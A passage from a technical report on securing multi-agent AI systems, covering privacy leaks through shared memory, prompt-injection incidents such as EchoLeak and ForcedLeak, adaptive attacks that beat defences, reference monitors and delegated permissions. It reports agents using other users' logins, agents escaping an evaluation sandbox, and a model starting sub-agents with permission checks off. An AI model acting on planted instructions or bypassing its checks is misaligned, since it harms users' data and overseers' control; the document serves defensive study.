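Filtering the final answer does not reduce this exposure. In a separate test without attackers, an output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied similar filtering to messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data the filter removed.

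*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and separated two questions that *AgentLeak* combines. It labelled each fact in 265 workplace scenarios by whether the task needed it and by which users could see it. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Human reviewers agreed with 80.6% of the labels about who could see a fact, so some of the recorded violations are debatable.

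Even the strongest models tested did not reliably withhold unsuitable facts or keep facts from the wrong users. Agents passed on unsuitable information more often when it looked relevant to the task. Giving each user a separate agent with only that user's data cut violations considerably, but largely because the agents shared less of everything. They also completed fewer tasks correctly.

### Summaries that mix restricted and open sources

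A summary can reveal a record without quoting it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with mutual information, *I*(*S*; *O*), the amount an output *O* reveals about private data *S*. Mutual information is zero only if *O* gives no clue to *S*. For example, saying that one department's pay is unusually high discloses no exact salary, but it reveals a good deal if the department has only two people.

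Suppose several agents work in a chain, and only the first has access to *S*. If the later agents receive nothing else related to *S*, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

*I*(*S*; *O*ₙ) ≤ *I*(*S*; *O*₁),

where *O*₁ is the first agent's output and *O*ₙ the last agent's. Later agents can't reveal more than the first one passed on, so the first hand-over is the best place to remove a field. The loop between the company's orchestrator and database agent breaks this condition, so removing salaries from one answer doesn't help if the next query can fetch them again.

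Who may read a summary depends on everything that went into it. If it draws on records *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, the safe audience is

*R*(*d*₁) ∩ *R*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*d*ₖ),

meaning the people who may read every one of them. A summary of the staff directory and the salary table should therefore go only to people cleared for salaries, unless someone with the authority to do so approves a wider release. Nothing in the finished paragraph shows which tables it came from, which is why some defences attach labels to data.

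*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example from a research group. An agent helps one scientist with crystallography experiments and saves the successful methods in a shared "playbook". Another user later asks what the group has been doing. Saving the methods and asking the question are both reasonable, but the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished work.

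### Shared memory and shared accounts

Shared memory can expose passwords as well as plans. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one store and checked which notes an agent would retrieve when it worked for a particular user. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the top five notes included another user's login.

The agents seldom used those logins. In 60 tasks, DeepSeek's model acted in another person's account between zero and three times, depending on how the notes were worded. The risk was higher when the user's own login was missing and the memory presented a single login from someone else as the user's. Each of the seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, then used that login in 28–33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4–15 of those runs. The researchers chose this setting because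 it was risky, so the figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in real systems.

Writing the owner's name in or before each login prevented most of the misuse. In comparisons that changed only the name, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. An instruction to use only the requester's logins worked less well. Claude Sonnet 5 still misused logins in 25 of 35 runs, down from 31. Naming the owner does not replace access control, because much of the misuse returned when the notes named the wrong owner. The name should therefore come from the login system, not a model's guess.

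Testing whether the agent finished its task won't reliably catch unauthorized access. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check while using another person's account. In one of those runs, it bought the requested earbuds with a stranger's saved card.

Giving each user a separate store removes the cause of these leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which any one of three measures blocked them: separate stores, a search filter based on ownership, or an ownership check on the results. But the filter must cover every way of retrieving data from the store. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that the product AgentMemory failed to keep users' data separate, and a later bug report identified a search function that lacked a filter.

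Another memory service had documented rules that limited less trusted agents to their own group's records. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when an agent requested a record by its identifier, the service checked only which customer organisation the agent belonged to, so a low-trust agent could read another group's records. The service already had the agent's identity, but the code that returned the record didn't use it. After a fix on May 31, 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

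Shared memory can also make answers wrong without disclosing anything. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless preferences saved for one user changed other users' results in 57–71% of selected tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For instance, one user defined "last year" as the past 12 months, and a later user got the wrong patient count as a result.

A single service account for all users creates a similar problem at the database. If the company's database agent logged in with one account that could read every table, its queries would carry the same identity whether the manager or an uncleared employee was asking, so the database would have no basis for refusing either. An employee could get a salary by asking for it, and only the model's judgement could prevent this. Gupta and colleagues' system with one all-access agent also relied on the model's judgement,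 and their results are a good reason to avoid doing so. Using the asker's own privileges, as Naik and colleagues did, is safer because OMNI-LEAK then works only when a cleared person is asking.

### Two leaks in commercial products

Security researchers have found similar leaks in products that companies already use. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak each involved one assistant rather than several agents, but in both cases the assistant read an outsider's text while it had an employee's access rights.

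The EchoLeak attack affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions by searching a user's email and files. Aim Labs found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send out any data in its context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier and its removal of links. Willison (2025) describes it as a familiar type of attack, which hides private data in a web address leading to the attacker's server.

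Copilot was designed to follow each user's permissions, and the user was entitled to see the data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports Aim Labs' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all, a restriction those permissions didn't cover. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

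ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Salesforce software stores companies' customer and sales records. Researchers at the security company Noma put instructions in the description field of a public sales-enquiry form. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent processed it and also sent customer data to an outside server. The data at risk included email addresses, sales plans and historical records, according to SC Media.

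One domain on Salesforce's list of trusted web domains had expired. According to the publisher O'Reilly, the researchers registered it for about five dollars, so the stolen data appeared to be going to a trusted address. A list of permitted destinations can therefore fail to protect data if it isn't kept up to date.

By September 8, 2025, Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun blocking agents from sending data to untrusted addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma's findings became public on September 25. These changes didn't stop the agent from following instructions written in a form. Dataconomy reports that Noma's Alon Tron told journalists the patches worked and that Salesforce was still working on the root cause.

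### Questions to ask at each hand-over

A reviewer can follow one restricted record through the company's system and stop at each hand-over. Writing the record to a log or saved note is also a hand-over, because people and later sessions can read it. For notes, *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the rule that a shared write "must narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it".

| Hand-over | Questions | Warning sign |
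|---|---|---|
| Database to database agent | Whose permissions does the query use? Does the user's question need this table? | One account serves everyone, or a question about departments leads to a query for social security numbers |
| Database agent to orchestrator | Which fields does the orchestrator need? What text from outsiders did the database agent read in the same session? | The answer contains whole rows, or a request that the user never made |
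| Orchestrator to notification agent | Does the message contain only what the email needs? Where did the address come from? | The orchestrator forwards its full history, or takes the address from a database row |
| Notification agent to recipients | Is every recipient cleared for every source behind the text? Who controls the destination now? | The mailing list includes uncleared staff, or a trusted domain has expired |
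| Any agent to memory or logs | Who can read the saved text? Did the login system supply the owner's name? | A note from a cleared session goes into a store that all staff share |
| Memory to a later session | Does every way of searching the store check the current user's access? | A search hides the record, but a request by identifier returns it |

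## Choosing what enforces the rules: the agent or the platform

Each hand-over in the company's system needs a rule, such as never emailing a restricted record to someone without clearance. The company can rely on its agents to follow that rule (self-enforcement) or have ordinary software check each action before it happens (platform-level enforcement). Many products do some of both, so the company has to decide which rules it can safely leave to a model's judgement.

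### Four forms of self-enforcement

The easiest option is to put the rule in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The company might tell its database agent to ignore any request that appears in a table row. A prompt can hold any rule that someone can put into words, and changing it takes minutes. Some developers also use prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the text is less likely to distract the model from its task.

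A model's developer can also fine-tune it on examples of injected text so that it learns to rank instructions by source. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two research systems trained this way. A company that rents a model has no control over this training, and the model's resistance to injection may change with the next version.

Marking and filtering deal with the untrusted text itself. Spotlighting, a marking method, uses special delimiters to show the model which parts of its input to trust. A filter is usually a small classifier trained to recognise known attacks. If it flags a web page or a reply, the software withholds that text.

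Finally, a second model can act as a guard, as Claude Code's permission reviewer does. Other guards use a hidden test. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably prompted by text the agent read rather than by the user's request.

A guard runs outside the agent, as platform-level enforcement does, but its verdict depends on how a model interprets text that an attacker may have written. For this reason, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* puts guards and filters in the same class as the agent. The paper sets three conditions for properly separating commands from data. Software must identify a text's source by the channel it came through, not by its wording. The software must do this before anything runs, in a way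 that the attacker's text can't alter. Nothing classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands.

The same paper includes a theorem that if a system decides only from the content of the text, some attacker-written text will pass as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. This is weaker than it sounds, because the probability could be one in a trillion and the theorem doesn't show how hard such a text would be to find. But it does explain why training alone can't provide a guarantee.

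Even a small failure rate is a problem when an attacker can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

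### What a reference monitor does

A reference monitor is the component that permits or refuses each requested action according to a policy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes its work in three steps. The model proposes an action, chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code then evaluates a function

σ(*a*, *x*, *c*) ∈ {allow, deny},

where *a* is the type of action, *x* its details, such as the recipient of an email, and *c* the context, such as who is using the system. If the answer is "allow", other trusted code carries out the action. The model never contacts the email service or the database directly.

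Suppose a planted complaint leads the company's notification agent to propose sending a false alarm to the whole staff. The policy allows only the communications office to write to everyone. The monitor looks up who started the session, finds a manager from another department, and blocks the message. The complaint can't affect the result, however persuasive it is, because the monitor's code compares an identity with a list and doesn't interpret the text.

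The guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. It includes the monitor, the policy, the operating system and whatever isolates the agent from other software, but not the model. The monitor must check every relevant action, a requirement known as complete mediation, and the agent must have no way to alter the monitor. Developers also try to keep the trusted computing base small, because less code is easier to check and gives an attacker fewer places to attack.

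A monitor can consist of several checks in different places, as long as together they cover every action. In the company's system, the database's access rules already act as a monitor for reads. OMNI-LEAK succeeded because nothing comparable checked where the notification agent sent the data. Messages between the agents need less control than emails and database queries, since a message alone changes nothing outside the system. A saved note needs more control than a message because another session can load it later.

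A monitor controls which actions happen, but an allowed action can still do harm. For example, if the manager agent is allowed to email the team, the monitor will let through an email containing a lie that an attacker planted.

### The argument for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, makes a detailed case for platform-level enforcement. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

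1. Agents read text that attackers can influence, and their models can't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Attackers have repeatedly beaten defences built into models, first in image recognition and then in language models.
3. A security guarantee should therefore hold however the model behaves.
4. Engineers have long built secure systems from unreliable components by enforcing limits outside those components.
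5. Real attacks on agents broke the well-known principles behind such limits.

The paper concludes that a platform should confine a model the way an operating system confines a program, without first deciding whether the program is trustworthy. It describes training as useful but insufficient.

The third step requires a judgement about harm as well as evidence about attacks. A company might reasonably accept a small chance of a bad restaurant recommendation, but not of a leaked salary table. The fourth premise relies on a comparison between agents and phone apps, which the paper acknowledges is imperfect. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent's task changes with each request, and ideally its permissions would too.

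For the fifth premise, the paper analyses eleven attacks on real products using five principles, including least privilege and complete mediation. A third, tamper resistance, means that an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base. Secure information flow means that sensitive data doesn't reach places it isn't allowed. The last principle, "human weak link", means that a design should account for people who misread a warning, set a policy badly or write a bug. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other four principles.

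| Attack | What happened | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot exfiltration | A message led Copilot to put private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin AI exposed ports | A web page led a coding agent to make its files public | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT "SpAIware" | Planted text entered long-term memory and caused later conversations to leak | Tamper resistance |
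| Amp command execution | A coding agent changed its own settings and ran unauthorised code | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek account takeover | An uploaded file led to the theft of a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator injection | A browsing agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Human weak link |
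| Devin AI secret leaks | A coding agent sent stored secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | A support ticket led a code editor to leak credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code exfiltration | A code file led the agent to leak keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to run an attacker's command | Least privilege, human weak link |

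Compared with its table, the paper's case descriptions add least privilege for SpAIware and both complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor AgentFlayer.

All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, which is unsurprising because almost any leak counts as a forbidden flow. The other principles are more informative because they suggest specific fixes. In the Amp case, for example, the agent shouldn't have been able to edit the settings that controlled it.

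The sample is also narrow. Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the related paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, published ten of the eleven attacks, and none of the descriptions involves one agent handing a task to another. The old principles describe these real failures well, but it is harder to tell whether the vendors could have applied them without making the products much less useful. By the paper's own account, a full repair in several cases depends on unsolved research problems.

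### How well models and their defences resist attack

The second premise is easier to test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one outside source that an agent read during a task, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

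Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal. The difference had little to do with general ability. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

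The average for Claude Opus 4.5 obscures differences between scenarios. At least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and none did in the rest. For all the models, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers kept benefiting from further attempts. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in 44–81% of trials.

These figures could overstate or understate the risk. Attackers saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are also lowered by counting only attacks that the model concealed. When unconcealed attacks are included, the most resistant models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. That higher figure is more relevant to a company worried about a false alarm to all staff,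 because the alarm does its damage even if everyone soon learns where it came from.

The competition tested models, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences that developers add to models, ten of them against prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used generous computing power and adaptive attacks, which they revised in response to each defence.

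| Form of self-enforcement | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and marking | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |
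| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Protection dropped sharply from the level measured with fixed attacks, which had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Many attacks on the trained models imitated the style of a system prompt, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's source from how it sounds. Successful attacks against filters often looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless notes.

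The study by Nasr and colleagues shows that a good score against known attacks gives little assurance that a defence will stop a determined attacker. This conclusion is more credible because the researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models. The study doesn't show that a company should expect a 96% failure rate, because the researchers kept revising their attacks, and their attacks on filters could use the filter's own confidence score as feedback, which a real attacker might not have. The defences were also tested on different models and tasks, so their rates can't be used to rank them.

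Newer models have improved further. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most resistant model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the later Gemini 3 Pro.

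A model's resistance to prompt injection depends on how the attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt even with safeguards on. A buyer therefore needs test results for the kind of agent it plans to run.

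### The advice of the National Cyber Security Centre

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, favours platform-level enforcement. He advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model, instead of only trying to stop malicious text from reaching it. He says designers should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to all the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

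He still sees value in self-enforcement. For example, marking outside text can make an attack harder. But he warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. He also warns against any product whose vendor promises to "stop" prompt injection.

David C also recommends a simple rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the notation used earlier for privileges, a session started by user *u* that has read text from people *p*₁ to *p*ₖ would have at most

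Priv(*u*) ∩ Priv(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(*p*ₖ).

This would have stopped OMNI-LEAK at its third step. Once the database agent had read the row planted by an uncleared employee, it would have lost access to the restricted table, even if a cleared manager was asking. However, the platform would need a record of who wrote each row, and the manager couldn't ask a question that required both tables.

### If models keep improving

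Platform checks may seem unnecessary if models become good enough at resisting attacks. If a future model failed once in ten million prompt injection attacks, a company might worry more about the security of its staff's passwords than about prompt injection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two replies. First, ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user authorised will sometimes be wrong even without an attacker. Second, a model can behave differently from one run to the next, and a small change in the input can produce a prohibited action. A company that switches to a cheaper model also keeps its written policy but not the old model's resistance to attacks.

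Two earlier findings strengthen the case for platform enforcement in multi-agent systems. In tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted direct attacks but not planted tasks that reached it through a sub-agent. Resisting injection also doesn't prevent leaks that involve no attacker, such as a salary summary sent to the wrong list. A platform check on the recipients would stop that email whatever its cause.

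A more resistant model still leaves fewer attacks for the platform to stop. Its resistance may be the only protection where nobody can write a suitable rule, and it may be enough for actions that are easy to undo, such as drafting a reply that a person will read.

### What outside checks cost

A strict policy can stop an agent from doing useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy for that task lets the agent only open the issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one. A good summary would cover both, but the policy doesn't let the agent open the second.

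The platform could write a new policy for the new request, but by then the agent has read outside text that might influence what it asks for. Clearing the agent's context first would be safe but would discard its earlier work.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that outside checks take engineering time and reduce speed and usefulness, but it gives no figures, which is a serious gap in its argument. It responds that policies can include controlled exceptions, some of which a person would approve. That helps only if the exceptions are rare enough for people to consider each one properly.

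A rule will probably block fewer legitimate actions if the agent's work is predictable. A rule that the company's notification agent may write only to addresses in the staff directory would almost never block a legitimate email. The same rule would stop a general assistant from emailing the customers, suppliers and job applicants it needs to reach. Dividing work among agents can help, because a rule is easier to write for an agent with one narrow job.

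### Rules that resist exact statement

A monitor needs a rule that code can evaluate, and many rules people care about don't have that form. "Do not share sensitive data" is easy to understand, but whether a fact is sensitive depends on who is asking and why. An agent's possible actions are also hard to list in advance because it can combine tools and visit any web address.

A platform may also observe actions at the wrong level of detail. A browser agent works by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish buying a ticket from cancelling one. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that applies its policy to the messages the browser sends to a website. Unlike the clicks, those messages indicate which action the agent is taking.

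One response is to have a language model translate the rule into a formal policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would require. If *N* is the rule in ordinary language and *P* the formal policy, then for every action *a* and every state *s* that the system can reach,

*N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* permits *a* in *s*.

Nobody can fully check whether *P* matches *N*, because *N* is ambiguous. According to the paper, to get close, researchers would have to specify what words like "sensitive" refer to in a particular system, make the comparison reliable enough to trust, and limit how far *P* can stray from *N*. Existing systems mostly accept the model's translation without such a check, so the monitor will enforce a mistaken policy just as reliably as a correct one.

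This objection is right about the general rule, but the company doesn't have to formalise that rule. It has already decided which tables are restricted and who has clearance, so it can require that once a session has queried a restricted table, its emails go only to cleared staff. A program can check this narrower rule, and it covers the worst leak, though it would also block harmless emails from that session to anyone else and wouldn't protect sensitive facts in the open tables.

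Another advantage of an exact policy is that the company can remove permitted actions without allowing any it previously refused. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because fixing one weakness can introduce another.

### Holes in the platform

Like all software, platforms have bugs. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in 2026, its agents got past the isolation around an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI, with no outside attacker directing them.

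Smaller cases show various other ways that outside checks fail. Researchers at Manifold Security found that Anthropic's browser extension waited for a user's click before running certain tasks but never checked that the click was real, so another extension could forge one (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

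An agent may also weaken permission checks without any attacker involved. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it started sub-agents with those checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. This matters in multi-agent systems because an orchestrator that can start an unchecked sub-agent is effectively unchecked too.

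*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures come from applying the principles incompletely and don't prove that containment is impossible. That is fair, but almost any breach can be described this way afterwards, so the reply can't show that the principles can be applied completely in a large system. The paper's better point is that after a failure, an explicit policy lets engineers explain why the platform allowed an action, compare the code with what it was supposed to do, and fix any mismatch. When a model has followed a planted instruction, there is usually no single line for them to correct.

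More capable models will also find more of the holes. The paper accepts that the model may attack the trusted computing base, so it proposes making the enforcing parts small and single-purpose. A company that depends on large, general-purpose services for isolation will find it much harder to defend against such attacks.

### Mixed designs and what each part can guarantee

Several systems divide the work between a model and fixed rules. Claude Code has a model that assesses proposed actions, a set of permission rules, and an optional sandbox that the operating system enforces. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent use a model to reason about a policy and then run executable checks. In CaMeL, a model writes a plan and separate software enforces a policy as it carries out the plan. GUARDIAN, which is designed for groups of agents, uses a learned detector to spot unusual behaviour and removes the flagged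 agents from later rounds.

In these designs, the guarantee comes from the fixed parts. For instance, GUARDIAN can reliably exclude an agent that its detector has flagged, but the detector may miss a compromised agent or flag a healthy one.

| Part | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules, training and marking | Nothing in every case, though they reduce how often attacks succeed | New attacks, and planted tasks that carry the wrong label |
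| Filter or guard model | Nothing in every case, though it catches crude attacks and can weigh meaning | Attacks revised to pass it, and false records of what the user approved |
| Permission rules outside the model | A refused action never runs, if every action passes through the check | Harmful use of allowed actions, and mistakes in the rules |
| Sandbox | The agent can't reach files or networks outside it, if the isolation works | Damage within the sandbox, and flaws in the isolation |

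The company should use fixed rules for the mass email and the restricted records, because each rule is easy to state and a single failure could be serious. The orchestrator's model can decide how to word a summary or which question to ask next, because no rule would help much there and a mistake usually does little harm. A filter on incoming complaints takes little enough effort to be worth adding. None of the three agents should be able to edit the rules or the software that applies them, and the orchestrator should not be able to start a sub-agent that is exempt from them.

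## Setting permissions and passing them from one agent to another

A platform can refuse to send the notification agent's false alarm only if it can identify which agent is making the request, whom that agent works for and what that person allowed. Ordinary access control records most of this information for people and conventional programs. Recording it for agents is harder because they choose their actions as they go and hand work to one another.

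### Setting up each agent

The company can set permissions for its three agents in four steps:

1. Give each agent its own identity and name a person who is responsible for it.
2. Give it only the tools and records that its task needs.
3. Issue credentials that expire quickly.
4. Check each action where it takes effect, such as at the database or the email service.

Separate identities matter because, as O'Reilly points out, the actions of agents that share a service account all look the same in the logs. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

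The second step covers more than choosing tools. The database agent may need a query tool, but the company can limit which tables and columns a query may read, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what the agent may pass on. Limiting tools alone would do little here, because the same query tool reads both the staff directory and the salary table.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. A fixed API key, which is a password for software, works for anyone who copies it until somebody replaces it. OAuth, a standard for letting one app use another app's data, instead uses access tokens that have an expiry time and a list of scopes, such as permission to read files. An agent still needs some credential to request its first token. Surapani and colleagues suggest that this credential should prove only which program is running, and that the platform should issue a separate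 token for acting after checking the user and the requested action. Expiry times remain a crude measure, because a token can outlast its task or expire partway through.

The fourth step involves a trade-off over where to put the check. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads a planted invitation asking for salary information to be emailed to an outside address. A check at the email service is hard to bypass, but it can use only the valid token and the outside recipient, so it must allow or refuse all such emails. A check in the orchestrator's software can also use the fact that the user asked only for a summary of meetings, but a sub-agent that reaches the email service by another route will bypass it. Surapani and colleagues recommend using both checks.

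### Why access to a tool doesn't authorise a request

If a finance agent is allowed to use a payment tool, a check on the tool's name alone will approve payments to suppliers and attackers alike. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between the tools an agent can invoke and the actions it is allowed to take. It adds that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next, so an agent that is allowed to read a document may still lack permission to send it.

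Surapani and colleagues give an example with invoices:

1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads an email that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance sub-agent and drops the limit that the user's task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
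6. The payment service can identify the caller, but it can't tell that the user never authorised a payment.

The finance agent is a confused deputy, and every identity check was correct. The fault is at step 4, which dropped the information that would have shown the payment was unauthorised. Adding "read-only" to the orchestrator's message would again rely on a model to follow it, so the limit needs to reach the payment service in a form that software can check.

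When a task does involve spending, the limit has to be more specific. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user wants the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, for at most $1,500, and a sub-agent finds one for $847. A proper check would compare the amount, destination and date with the user's limits and confirm that the card belongs to the user. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to pass all of this information from the user to the payment service.

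Popular software for building agents doesn't make such checks by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) summarises an audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026). All of them let a developer restrict which tools an agent could use, but none rechecked the values in each call, such as the payee, before running it.

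### Delegation that can only shrink

A limit survives a hand-over if delegation can only reduce authority. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions held along its delegation chain, leaving out any that have expired. If *G*(*u*) is the user's set of permissions and *G*(*a*₁) to *G*(*a*ₙ) are the sets held by the agents in the chain, then

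*E*ₙ = *G*(*u*) ∩ *G*(*a*₁) ∩ … ∩ *G*(*a*ₙ).

Intersecting with another set can't add a permission, so *E*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *E*ₙ. The last agent in a chain of any length therefore can't do anything that the user couldn't.

Suppose a user may use permissions {A, B, C}, the orchestrator received {A, B} for this task, and the sub-agent holds {B, C, D}. The four letters could stand for the following actions:

| Permission | User | Orchestrator | Sub-agent | Allowed |
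|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the salary table | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B: read the staff directory | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| C: correct the staff directory | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D: delete old records | No | No | Yes | No |

Only B is in all three sets. If the database checked only the sub-agent's credential, it would also allow C and D, and the user could delete records through the agent without having permission to do so. Checking both the user and the sub-agent would rule out D but still allow C, which the user holds but didn't pass to the orchestrator. The database therefore needs to check the whole chain. Tallam argues that existing policy engines usually reduce the chain to one member, typically the most recent caller.

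The intersection rule would not stop OMNI-LEAK by itself. The manager in that attack has clearance to read the restricted table, so if both agents are also allowed to read it, the table stays in the intersection. The rule helps only if the company limits the first grant to what the task needs, such as only the staff directory for a question about someone's department.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes that trusted software turn the user's authorization into a "root grant", which specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may delegate the task. Each delegation can narrow any of these limits but can't widen them, and a reference monitor outside the model checks every operation that moves data. The software should finalize the grant before outside text can influence it.

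A strict intersection can also block legitimate work if the permissions don't fit the way the work is divided. In O'Reilly's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to arrange a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent should be able to move money, but if everyone in the chain must have permission to move money, the bank will refuse every transfer. The designer could instead give the payer and the bookkeeper permission to request a particular payment, and let the banking agent move money only when a request carries that permission.

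### Tokens that carry their own limits

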